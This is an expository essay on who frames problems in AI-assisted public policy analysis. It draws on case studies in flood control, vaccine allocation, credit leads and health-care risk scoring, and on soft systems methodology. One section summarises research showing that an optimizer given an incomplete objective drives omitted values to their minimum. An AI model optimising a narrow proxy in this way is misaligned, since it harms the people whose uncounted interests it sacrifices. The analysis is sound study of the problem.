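# Who frames the problem when AI systems assist in public policy analysis

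## What is problem framing, and who does it in policy analysis?

Problem framing is the part of policy analysis that defines the problem, by setting its boundary and choosing which objectives, constraints, options and measures count. Policy analysis means comparing courses of action for a government or another public body, and it draws heavily on economics, statistics and operations research (the use of mathematical models to guide decisions). Framing comes before any comparison of options and limits what the comparison can find. AI systems now do some of the searching, drafting and calculating that officials and analysts used to do themselves, which raises the question of who makes the framing choices when AI is involved.

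Suppose a city council asks its staff to "do something about heat deaths". Nobody can analyze that request yet, because it leaves open whether the council means this summer or the next thirty years, whether it cares about illness as well as death, how much it will spend, and whether it would consider planting trees as well as opening air-conditioned libraries at night. An analyst who went straight to the data would answer all of these questions, probably without noticing.

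The council has what Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, calls a problem situation, an unsettled set of conditions that people worry about. He takes the term from the philosopher John Dewey. People form a problem by analyzing the situation, and different people form different ones. Dunn's example is the rising water in Florida's canals. An analyst can write an equation that relates the height of the water to the number of spillways and the level in the holding pools. The equation looks tidy, but it leaves out residents' disagreements about how fast the sea is rising, whether to pay for spillways, and how pure the stored water must be before anyone should drink it.

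### The choices that make up a framing

A problem statement describes what is wrong and usually implies a cause. Heat deaths can be framed as a failure of emergency care, of housing, or of contact with old people who live alone, and each framing leads the analyst to a different department. In Dunn's similar example about air pollution, one person blames owners who seek profit, another blames managers who seek promotion and points out that socialist economies polluted just as badly, and a third blames consumers who want powerful engines and air travel.

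Boundary judgments settle which people, effects and time spans the analysis includes. In *Policy Analysis*, a checklist drawn from his work as an analyst and adviser, the decision theorist Raiffa (1982) recalls a seminar on the best locations for firehouses in New York City. A critic objected that the real problem was how to prevent fires, which depended on the city's housing stock. Others said the real problem was the distribution of income, and the suggestions kept getting broader. Raiffa has no rule for where to stop. He thinks the analyst has to choose a part of the problem small enough to handle and large enough to matter, and then revisit that choice as the work goes on.

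Objectives state what the policy is for. A fundamental objective is something people value for its own sake in the decision, such as fewer deaths. A means objective, such as having more residents within a short walk of a cool room, matters only because it serves a fundamental one. A city that confuses the two can open many cool rooms that the people at risk never visit. Most policies have several fundamental objectives. For American nuclear energy policy, Raiffa listed economic, environmental, health, safety and socio-political objectives, with the socio-political ones ranging from civil liberties to weapons proliferation.

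Weights are numbers that set how much each objective counts relative to the others. Some comparisons trouble hardly anyone, such as Raiffa's example that preventing one case of blindness matters more than preventing five cases of measles. How much an agency would spend to save a life is a harder question, and Raiffa suggests first checking whether the answer would change the decision.

Constraints are whatever the analysis treats as fixed, such as a budget, a law or a promise not to raise local taxes. The option set is the list of policies the analysis compares. Raiffa thought inventing good alternatives was the greatest contribution analysis could make, but he admitted that analysts often ignore options their formal tools cannot easily handle.

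The remaining choice is how to measure the problem. The city can count the death certificates that name heat as a cause, or it can estimate how many more people died than is usual for the time of year, and the two totals may differ widely. Many measures are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they care about. Proxies can themselves produce disagreements. Raiffa describes two experts who value illness and death in exactly the same way but disagree about how air quality affects health. If they are asked to trade one air quality reading off against another, they will seem to disagree about values.

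Psychologists often use "framing" in a narrower sense. The philosopher Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, distinguishes a wide sense, in which anyone who analyzes a decision must first delineate it, from a narrow sense, in which the description of a decision problem affects what people choose. In the best-known experiment on the narrow sense, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Seventy-two percent chose the program with the certain outcome when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. The council's difficulty is of the wide kind, because minimizing deaths and minimizing years of life lost are different problems, however neutrally anyone words them.

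### The same choices in mathematical form

A problem formulation is a framing that someone has written precisely enough to analyze or compute. In operations research it often takes this general form:

choose x from X to maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b

Here x is one possible policy, for example a given number of cool rooms at given addresses. X is the option set, so a policy that nobody put into X cannot come out as the answer, however good it is. The function f is the objective function, the quantity to make as large as possible (or as small as possible, if it counts something bad). With several objectives it is often a weighted sum:

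f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

In the city's case, f₁ might be deaths avoided and f₂ hospital admissions avoided, with w₁ and w₂ as their weights. Both f₁ and f₂ contain a measure, such as a rule for counting heat deaths, and a boundary judgment about which people and years to include. In the constraint, g(x) is what the policy uses up or inflicts, such as money spent, and b is the most the city will accept.

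Whether something belongs in f or in g is also a value judgment. If money appears only as a budget limit, a plan that costs half the budget scores no better than one that spends it all and saves as many lives, while a plan that goes one dollar over is rejected. If cost is a weighted term in f, every dollar trades against lives at a fixed rate. How to add up the results is another choice. A simple sum over residents treats ten deaths avoided in one poor district as equal to ten avoided across the city, and a council concerned about fairness may disagree.

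Raiffa observed that many studies go wrong at the objective function, and he deplored dropping objectives that are hard to quantify, such as aesthetics or ethical traditions. The problem statement has no symbol of its own. Before an analyst can define x as a list of cool rooms, someone has to decide that the city has a cool-room problem rather than, say, a housing problem.

### Wicked problems and the error of the third kind

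Some writers doubt that public problems fit this form. The best-known case is by the planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973), whose *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* distinguishes "tame" from "wicked" problems. A tame problem has a definite solution and a test for whether someone has found it. A wicked problem has no rule for when to stop collecting information, and people lack the shared values needed to judge the outcome. They argued that a plural society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so talk of optimal solutions makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". In the notation above, the qualifications are the choices of X, f, g and b. Once someone fixes these, an optimum may well exist, but it is an optimum only for people who accept the choices.

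Dunn objects that "wicked" is a leftover category, usually defined by the features of tame problems that wicked ones lack, which tells an analyst little about what to do. He suspects that the word is popular partly because of its rhetorical force. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, held that badly structured problems become well structured as people solve them. His example was the design of a battleship for the British navy. Each department had a clear task, but the tasks conflicted, and the departments used meetings and shared rules to gradually reach a design the navy could build. The example supports Simon's view, but it depends on a First Sea Lord who could direct the departments. No one has similar authority over the residents, landlords and taxpayers whom a heat policy affects.

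Statistics has a related idea. Statisticians speak of errors of the first kind (seeing an effect that is not there) and of the second kind (missing one that is). *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of its cases, an engineer brought a busy statistician a list of particle sizes, explained that his method could not detect particles below a certain diameter, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician handed him a paper on samples with a missing lower end. But the timing of the measurements had fixed the diameters on the list, so they were not a sample. The quantity that varied was the percentage of particles larger than each diameter. The engineer checked his arithmetic and found nothing wrong, and the mistake came to light only because one of his results fell far outside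 a table in the paper.

Kimball blamed poor communication on both sides, and held that the consultant had the greater duty to ask. Decision theorists then widened the idea. Raiffa discussed it in a 1968 book, where he described making the error himself. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined it as the chance that someone has solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. In Dunn's account, an analyst commits the error by applying a technique built for agreed problems, such as cost-benefit analysis, where the people involved still disagree about what the problem is.

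The two ideas are in tension, because an error of the third kind requires a right problem, and Rittel and Webber deny that social policy has objectively right answers. In a story that Dunn retells, tenants of an office building complain about slow elevators. Engineers propose more elevators, faster ones or computerized control, but each option is too expensive. A junior employee suggests mirrors in the lobbies, and afterwards the waits seem short. Dunn counts the mirrors as the correct formulation, since the complaints came from boredom. But a tenant who keeps missing appointments might see them as a way to stop people noticing the problem. Kimball's engineer had a definite problem because he knew what he wanted to find out, but in public policy somebody has to have the standing to say which problem is the right one.

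### Who frames on paper

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the British civil service's guidance from the Government Analysis Function, updates a 2015 edition and covers every type of analysis, including AI. It defines four roles. The commissioner is the minister, official or body that asks for an analysis and answers for its use. The analyst designs and carries out the work. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, checks it, and an approver scrutinizes both the work and the checking.

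Most framing takes place during a stage called engagement and scoping. The commissioner tells the analyst about the important aspects of the problem, its scope and its constraints. Together they identify the question, the context and the boundaries, which the analyst writes into a specification document. The commissioner signs off the document and is formally responsible for the framing. If the commissioner cannot present a well-defined problem, they may use problem structuring methods, which are procedures for agreeing as a group on what the problem is before trying to solve it.

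These duties differ in strength. The book uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for things people must either do or explain not doing, and "may" for good ideas. The analyst and the assurer "shall" be separate people, the commissioner "should" sign the specification, and the assurer "may" confirm that the early conversations went far enough for a full understanding of the problem. The book therefore requires an independent check of the analysis but not of the question.

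The Government Analysis Function asks for both verification, which checks that an analysis meets its design requirements, and validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. It also expects good analysis to challenge the commissioner's views. Validation should catch an analyst who misunderstood the request, as Kimball's statistician did. It is less likely to catch a commissioner who asked the wrong question, because it checks the analysis against the commissioner's requirements.

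The public has no role of its own in the scheme. The guidance treats members of the public as people the analysis may affect, which is a reason to check it more carefully, and as readers of publications and of answers to Freedom of Information requests. It also allows that some projects may need a wider range of perspectives during scoping, and elected ministers can claim to speak for the public when they commission work. But none of the four roles requires anyone to consult a tenant in an overheated apartment before the commissioner signs.

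### Language models, predictive models and optimizers

Three kinds of AI system matter for this question, and they need different amounts of framing before they can start.

A language model is a system trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. It is what people usually mean by an AI adviser, and officials can ask it to search, summarize, draft or recommend. Given a request as vague as the council's, it will still return a plan, so the plan has to contain framing choices that nobody in the city made explicitly.

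A predictive model uses patterns in past data to estimate something unknown, such as which residents are likely to need a hospital bed during a heatwave. Someone must first choose the model's target variable, the outcome it will predict, and find a proxy if nobody has recorded that outcome.

An optimizer searches the option set for the policy with the best value of the objective function within the constraints. It needs the complete formulation before it can start, and it will run even if that formulation is not sensible.

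The choice of what a model predicts is easily mistaken for a technical detail. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of police forecasting models that use arrests as a proxy for crime. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, the model reproduces that pattern. Its accuracy score will not reveal this, because the test data contain the same bias as the training data. In the Government Analysis Function's scheme, the analyst defines the prediction at the design stage, after scoping. The commissioner should also sign the design document, but there the choice appears among decisions about software, data and testing.

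### Who frames in practice

Passi and Barocas studied such a choice as it was made. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, collecting more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which gathered details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

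At first, staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought of the person's salary, others of whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team settled on whether the dealer would be able to finance the purchase. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. Then the data scientists found that few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so there was too little data to learn from. Credit scores looked like a substitute, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped between suppliers. The business analysts suggested a simpler approach. Market research and trade wisdom held that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the task became to predict whether a score was above or below 500.

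At best, the model did slightly better than a coin flip on the leads near that line, and the company halted the project. A business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of distinguishing between low credit scores. He did not mention the difficulty of defining a good lead, the problem the project had started with.

Each step dealt with a practical obstacle: missing data, the price of outside datasets or the needs of the algorithm. According to Passi and Barocas, the staff never explicitly debated the ethical side. The two formulations would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it repeats the dealers' existing preferences. The 500 line could connect people with dealers who had not lent to similar borrowers before, but it could also exclude everyone below the line, including people some dealers would have financed.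 Passi and Barocas do not think either is plainly fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or weakening the dealers' existing biases. Nobody at CarCorp had to state which mattered more.

The business side, whose role was roughly that of a commissioner, took part throughout and supplied the 500 threshold itself, so the technicians did not take the decision away from their client. The evidence is limited to a single case, which the researchers chose because problem formulation was especially visible in it, although they report similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

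CarCorp was a company, not a ministry. A ministry has auditors and legal duties toward the people it affects. Under the Government Analysis Function's guidance, it should also log each decision, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off. Such a log would at least have recorded CarCorp's switch from dealers' decisions to credit scores. But it might not have prompted anyone to object, since the switch would have been logged as a remedy for missing data.

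## How much does the framing decide the recommendation?

Suppose the city council that asked its staff to do something about heat deaths now has a fixed budget and three plans, each of which would use all of it. Plan A opens cooling centers and would avert 6 deaths a year for 10 years, 70 percent of them in the poorest district. Plan B installs air conditioning in people's homes and would avert 10 deaths a year for 10 years, 30 percent of them in that district. Plan C plants trees, which would avert no deaths for 10 years while they grow and then 12 a year for the next 30. The numbers are invented, but everyone in the example accepts them, so any disagreement about which plan is best comes from the framing.

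| What the council asks for | A: cooling centers | B: home air conditioning | C: trees | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted next summer | 6 | 10 | 0 | B |
| Deaths averted next summer in the poorest district | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0 | A |
| Deaths averted over 40 years | 60 | 100 | 360 | C |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 51 | 85 | 175 | C |
| The same, discounted at 8% a year | 40 | 67 | 63 | B |

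Each plan wins under at least one framing. All the phrases in the left-hand column sound like ordinary descriptions of the council's goal, so a council member who saw only one of them in a staff memo might not notice that it had determined which plan won.

An analyst can calculate how far each choice has to move before the winner changes. For the time span, the change comes at 19 years. After 18 years the trees have averted 96 deaths and the air conditioners 100, but after 19 years the trees are ahead with 108. A council that looks 20 years ahead therefore gets the same answer as one that looks 40 years ahead.

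Discounting means counting later effects for less than earlier ones. At an annual rate r, a death averted in year t counts as 1/(1+r)^t of a death averted now, which gives these totals:

B = 10 × [1/(1+r) + … + 1/(1+r)^10]

C = 12 × [1/(1+r)^11 + … + 1/(1+r)^40]

The trees still lead by 76 to 70 at a discount rate of 7 percent, but they trail by 63 to 67 at 8 percent, and the two plans tie at about 7.5 percent. Whether to discount lives at all is a moral question, but here people who would use 2 percent and people who would use 5 percent both choose trees.

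The council may also care about the whole city while giving extra weight to the poorest district. If a death there counts w times as much as a death elsewhere, next summer's score is 1.8 + 4.2w for the cooling centers and 7 + 3w for the air conditioners. The cooling centers score higher only if w is above 4.3. Some people who want to help the poorest district first would accept that weight and others would not, but few would have guessed it from the phrase "with a focus on equity". The cooling centers' win also depends on the short time span. Over 40 years, the trees would avert more deaths in the poorest district (43 against 42) if as little as 12 percent of their benefit reached it.

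Someone who invents an example can choose its result, so the example shows only what is possible. Studies of real decisions show how large the effect of framing can be.

### The same goal with a different objective function

Four large reservoirs stand upstream of Hanoi in Vietnam's Red River basin, and their operators face a trade-off every monsoon. Low water levels leave room to catch a flood but mean less hydropower and irrigation water. Engineers designed one of the reservoirs, Hoa Binh, to lower the highest flood peak observed at Hanoi from 14.8 meters to 13.3, just below the top of the city's 13.4-meter dikes.

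A ministry could ask for rules that "minimize flood damage" without realizing that the phrase can be defined mathematically in several ways. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) compared four formulations of the reservoir problem, which differed in their objectives, their constraints and how they calculated each objective. Some objectives were averages over many simulated years (expected values), while others judged a policy by its worst result (min-max). For each formulation, the team used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to search for good operating rules. They then scored the rules from each formulation on the objectives of the other three.

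The rules that minimized expected flood damage raised the risk of catastrophic floods, to the benefit of hydropower. This can happen because a rare disaster adds little to an average. A flood that comes once in 500 years and causes $10 billion in damage adds only $20 million a year to expected damage, while one estimate puts average flood damage in the delta at $130 million a year. An optimizer that also counts electricity can therefore give up protection against the rare flood with little increase in expected damage. Min-max objectives, which judge policies by their worst result, give rare disasters more weight, but Quinn and colleagues found that they were unstable and gave a poor picture of the trade-offs.

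The study left out other uncertainties, such as changes in the climate, to isolate the effect of the formulation. It therefore shows that the formulation matters a good deal, but not whether it matters more than those uncertainties.

COVID-19 vaccination involved a plainer choice of objective. In early 2021 governments had too few doses and had to decide who would get them first. Older people were much more likely to die if they caught the virus. But *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of vaccine models (Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka, 2024), points out that they were also less mobile and active. A government could vaccinate older people to protect them directly, or it could vaccinate the younger adults who did more to spread the virus.

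In *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) compared giving the vaccine first to people under 20, adults aged 20 to 49, all adults, or adults aged 60 and over with offering it to everyone at once. Their model simulated a year of an epidemic in a population with the ages and contact patterns of the United States. In the main runs, the vaccine was 90 percent effective, 0.2 percent of the population received it each day, and at most 70 percent of any age group would take it.

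When the virus spread fairly fast, with each case infecting 1.5 others at the start, vaccinating people over 60 first led to the fewest deaths, while vaccinating people aged 20 to 49 first led to the fewest infections. Both results held at every vaccine efficacy the team tested in this scenario, from 30 to 100 percent. A health minister who asks for the plan that "best controls the epidemic" has not said whether to minimize deaths or infections. An analyst who takes the phrase to mean infections will recommend vaccinating people aged 20 to 49 first, which leads to more deaths than starting with people over 60.

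There is a reasonable case for counting infections, since an infection can cause lasting illness and lost work even when nobody dies. Bubar and colleagues note that their method could equally minimize hospital admissions, intensive care use or economic cost, but a minister cannot learn from the model which of these to minimize.

### A proxy that looked accurate

The choice of what to predict affected people who wanted a car loan at CarCorp, and a similar choice in American health care has affected far more people. Health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

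Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm of this type. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later medical records and costs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the health system treated that prediction as a measure of need. The algorithm did not use race, and it was unbiased as a predictor of cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

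The results looked very different when the researchers compared patients' health instead of their cost. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the system automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The gap arose because spending was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues trace this to barriers to getting care, and to how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

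Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the group above the cutoff. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, one by one, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share rose to 46.5 percent. This figure, the study's best known, measures the whole gap in health, not the effect of changing the prediction target.

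In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way and changed only the target, meaning what each model predicted. This nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1 percent when the target was total cost to 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. When the target was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), the share was 21.0 percent.

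Ordinary measures of performance would not have revealed this, because each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others. The patients that the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs and 10.5 percent of chronic conditions, while those that the chronic-conditions model ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of costs and 14.8 percent of chronic conditions. An analyst could have defended any of the models. Cost was a sensible target in some respects, since the program existed partly to save money and insurers already recorded what they paid.

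Human judgment did little to correct the result. The algorithm scored patients by predicted cost, but it only referred them, and their doctors had a say in who enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, while picking those a model predicted to be sickest within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

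The problem was fairly easy to fix once someone had found it. The manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the measured bias by 84 percent. It is harder to notice that the target is the problem. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 graduate students to define a prediction task, identify a harm it could cause and suggest where the harm came from. The students had all taken a machine learning course and had just heard a lecture on the subject. In the group that chose organ transplants, some members described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, while others described it as predicting who would receive one.

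### Who writes the option set

In all of these cases the objective changed while the list of possible policies stayed much the same, but the list matters too. The five strategies in the vaccine study each ranked people by age alone, so none of them matches the order that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose. That order began with health care staff and residents of long-term care homes, followed by frontline essential workers together with people aged 75 and over. According to *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy*, the agency considered scientific evidence, feasibility and ethics.

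Bubar and colleagues openly limited their options by assuming that health care workers would come first and studying the doses that followed. But whoever draws up a list of options can use it to get their way, even when someone else makes the final decision.

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this kind of power in 1978. In the model, a proposer makes a single offer, and the decider either accepts it or keeps the status quo. Suppose the city now spends $2 million a year on heat protection, the council would ideally spend $5 million, and the head of the responsible department wants $10 million. The council prefers amounts closer to $5 million. Rejecting the offer would leave spending $3 million below that ideal, so the council will accept an offer up to $3 million above it. The department head therefore proposes $8 million.

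The council had the final vote and used it sensibly, yet it is no better off than before. If it could have amended the proposal, it would have chosen 5.

In general, if the decider's ideal is d and the status quo q lies below it, the highest offer that passes is 2d − q. The proposer's power therefore grows as the status quo gets worse for the decider. In a city that already spent $4 million, the department head could get at most $6 million. In a city that spent nothing, the council would accept the full $10 million, because it would rather spend far too much than leave people unprotected.

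A longer list does not necessarily help. If the department offers a choice of 8, 9 and 12, the council still ends up with 8, which may even look moderate beside the other two. A rival proposal closer to 5 would help, as would the right to send the list back. Government commissioners often have that right, so the model overstates the power of their analysts. But commissioners have to suspect that a better option exists before they ask for it, and those who depend on the analyst for information may have no reason to suspect it.

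Romer and Rosenthal's proposer knows what it wants and what the decider will accept. An AI adviser that drafts a list of options may have no preferred budget, and then there is no reason to expect it to propose $8 million rather than $4 million. The council's approval would still be weak evidence that the list was good, because the council would approve any budget from $2 million to $8 million.

### Stronger optimization and missing objectives

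If the council forgets an objective, the damage is limited when there are only three plans to choose from, but it can be greater when an optimizer can adjust thousands of details at once. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about what happens when the objective function leaves out something people care about.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, such as safety, money left over or the health of one district. People's true utility U rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The optimizer receives an objective function that contains only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising the objective's value until it is as close to its maximum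 as it can get.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. As long as one is above its floor, the optimizer can still raise the score by shifting resources from it to an attribute that the objective function includes, because the loss isn't counted.

Hitting the floor is disastrous only under some conditions, which are given in the main theorem. For any level of true utility, however low, the optimizer will eventually push true utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective function that is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, exactly when the model meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. It holds, for example, when U and C are sums of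 separate terms for each attribute and extra amounts of an attribute bring less and less benefit for the resources they use.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. True utility is therefore highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the designers have the system optimize only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two attributes cannot fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and a total of about 14. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell quickly, whichever two attributes the designers included.

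That curve explains why a better optimizer can be worse for the people it serves. A weak optimizer may stop finding improvements while true utility is still rising, but a stronger one with the same objective function continues past the point where true utility peaks. An official who tests an incomplete objective on a small scale with a crude tool could therefore see good results and reasonably conclude that the objective was sound.

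How far this applies to policy depends on the assumptions. The optimizer has to run long enough without anyone revising its objective function, and the theorem doesn't show how soon the harm begins. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth adds that the theorem doesn't show that people will end up worse off than they are today, because the floors may not be low enough. Suppose people care equally about happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, and the optimizer counts only happiness. In Neth's example, it ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. People who started with 3 of each are worse off, but people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can obviously fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

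Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose the objective omits an attribute that is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Then optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. A council can apply this test by checking whether its objective function omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh any reduction in heat deaths. Residents' privacy might qualify if one way to prevent deaths is to install monitors in the homes of old people.

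Constraints can act as floors. If the law guarantees the poorest district a minimum level of protection, an optimizer that counts only total deaths cannot leave that district unprotected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the optimizer must leave all the omitted attributes unchanged. Another remedy is to let people update the objective function as the optimizer runs, provided that it does not waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. Neth doubts that either remedy is practical, since people use proxies mostly because they cannot measure the other attributes. The alternative Neth finds plausible for public policy is to stop optimizing when things get worse, but that works only if people can see the damage in time. The operators of the Red River reservoirs could follow a bad flood rule for decades before a flood exposed it.

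### Recommendations that survive a change of framing

Some recommendations do not depend on the framing, or depend on it much less than people expect. Suppose the council's staff found a plan D that used the same budget and, starting next summer, averted 13 deaths a year for 40 years, 520 in total, with 6.5 of each year's 13 in the poorest district. No other plan matches D on deaths averted next summer, in that district, or over the 40 years, and no discount rate would change the result. On these measures, D would be alone on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. The council could adopt it without agreeing on which objective the plan should serve.

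Even without a plan D, the council can settle part of the question. Anyone who counts all residents equally can rule out the cooling centers, because the air conditioners avert more deaths in every year in which the cooling centers avert any. The council also doesn't have to choose between a 2 percent and a 5 percent discount rate, since the recommendation is trees at either rate.

In the vaccine study, when the virus spread slowly, with each case infecting 1.15 others at the start, vaccinating people aged 20 to 49 first was best for reducing infections, deaths and years of life lost. Ministers who disagreed about which of these to prioritize could therefore have agreed on the policy. The best strategy for reducing deaths depended on how fast the virus spread. In the US version of the model, starting with people over 60 led to the fewest deaths if each case infected 1.3 others or more, and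 starting with people aged 20 to 49 did so if each case infected 1.2 or fewer. The choice also mattered less under slow spread, because the strategies that started with adults differed little in deaths once there was enough vaccine for a quarter of the population.

This kind of agreement covers only the framings that someone has tried. Analysts often test a recommendation by varying their inputs and seeing whether the answer changes. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports on later work in which Quinn and colleagues argue that such tests are not neutral in water planning, because they contain assumptions about how widely uncertain factors can vary and whether they vary together. Plan D scores best on every measure in the council's table, but a council that also counted electricity bills or carbon emissions would have to check it again.

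## How do analysts structure a problem before solving it?

A council can test a plan only against framings that someone has thought of, and for decades operations research offered little help in thinking of them. Russell Ackoff, who had co-written one of the field's first textbooks, took up this weakness in *The future of operational research is past* (1979). He wrote that managers face "messes", systems of changing problems that interact, and that analysts extract individual problems from them. Heat deaths, for example, belong to a mess that also includes rents, electricity bills, burglary and the number of old people who live alone. Ackoff criticized the field's idea of optimization and its pursuit of objectivity, and wanted to rethink its methods, practice and teaching. He had been blunter in a 1972 address, where he compared conferences to wakes at which speakers told "how messes were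 murdered by reducing them to problems" (quoted in his obituary by INFORMS, the American society for the field, 2009).

Checkland (1981), in *Formulating Problems for Systems Analysis*, describes a related failure. Analysts who advised a Western European government complained to him and a colleague that ministers ignored their comparisons of options and always decided "for purely political reasons". Checkland thought the analysis was at fault, because the ministers, as politicians, had political consequences among their objectives and the analysts had tended to leave these out. The analysts could have answered that public policy should not serve a party's interests, but that would have been a disagreement with the ministers about the purpose of the decision, which further modeling would not have settled.

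Checkland called a problem "hard" if it consists of choosing a means to a known end, and "soft" if the ends are unclear. Most real problems are partly both. A city that wants to place 12 cool rooms within a short walk of as many old people as possible has a hard problem, which an optimizer can solve. Whether the city should want cool rooms is a soft problem. Checkland advised analysts not to commit to one point of view at the start or think about solutions too soon, remarking that a fanatic for queuing theory will always see a queuing problem.

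Problem structuring methods came largely from British researchers who wanted to help people decide what problem to solve. In *What's the Problem?*, his 1996 introduction to these methods, Jonathan Rosenhead wrote that traditional techniques offer "remarkably little assistance in deciding what the problem is". A group that uses the newer methods may end up with a well-defined project that it can analyze in the usual way, or its members may understand the situation well enough to agree on what to do without any calculation.

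### Soft systems methodology

Checkland and his colleagues at Lancaster University began work on soft systems methodology in 1969, after they found that ordinary systems engineering didn't work on messy management problems in companies. His retrospective, *Soft Systems Methodology* (2000), describes how the method works.

The analyst starts with a rich picture, a drawing of the people in the situation, their worries and the links between them. Checkland prefers drawings to prose because a picture shows many relationships at once. To study heat deaths, the analyst might interview nurses, tenants, landlords and the electricity company. The drawing might show an old man who keeps his windows shut at night for fear of burglars, a landlord who forbids window air conditioners, and a company that cuts off customers who haven't paid their bills. The analyst shows the drawing to the people interviewed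 and asks what is wrong with it. Checkland's team did this in a study of a British health authority and one of its hospitals. The picture was so tangled that it became known as "the briar patch", but people's corrections improved it and showed what they thought the main issues were.

Next the analyst writes several root definitions. Each describes an activity in the form "do P by Q in order to achieve R", which covers what to do, how and why. For the city, one might be to check on isolated residents every day of a heatwave by sending volunteers to their doors in order to reduce deaths. Another might be to make apartments safe to sleep in by requiring landlords to shade and insulate them in order to reduce deaths.

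The analyst then checks each definition against a list with the acronym CATWOE. The letters stand for:

- customers, who gain or lose from the activity
- actors, who carry it out
- transformation, the change from an input to an output
- worldview (*Weltanschauung* in German), the belief that makes the change seem worthwhile
- owner, who could stop the activity
- environment, whatever the people involved take as given

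The visiting scheme's worldview is that people die because nobody notices they are ill, and the scheme treats the city's buildings as part of the environment, which it takes as fixed. In the housing scheme, the transformation changes the buildings. Staff who have argued for months about budgets might discover from these two definitions that they disagree about whether the buildings can change.

The output of a transformation has to be the input in a changed state, and many people get this wrong. Checkland's example is a definition that turns "need for food" into "food", although a need cannot become food. A plan to turn "money for heat protection" into "fewer deaths" has the same mistake, because money is a resource and the plan omits what the money would change.

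For each definition, the analyst draws a conceptual model, which shows the linked activities that the definition logically requires. Checkland thinks this should take about 20 minutes. The visiting scheme needs someone to list the isolated residents, recruit volunteers, watch the forecast, make the visits and call a nurse when necessary. Someone also has to monitor whether the visits happen (efficacy), whether they use as few resources as possible (efficiency) and whether they help prevent deaths (effectiveness).

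The model is a tool for questioning the real situation, not a description of the city, so it would make no sense to test its accuracy. People go through its activities and ask whether anyone does them now, and how well. The council might learn that its health department has a list of isolated residents but has never shared it with the staff who run the cool rooms. At a petrochemical company with no innovation department, Checkland's team modeled "a system to innovate". Research, production and marketing staff were already doing many of the activities in the model, but nobody was doing some of the others.

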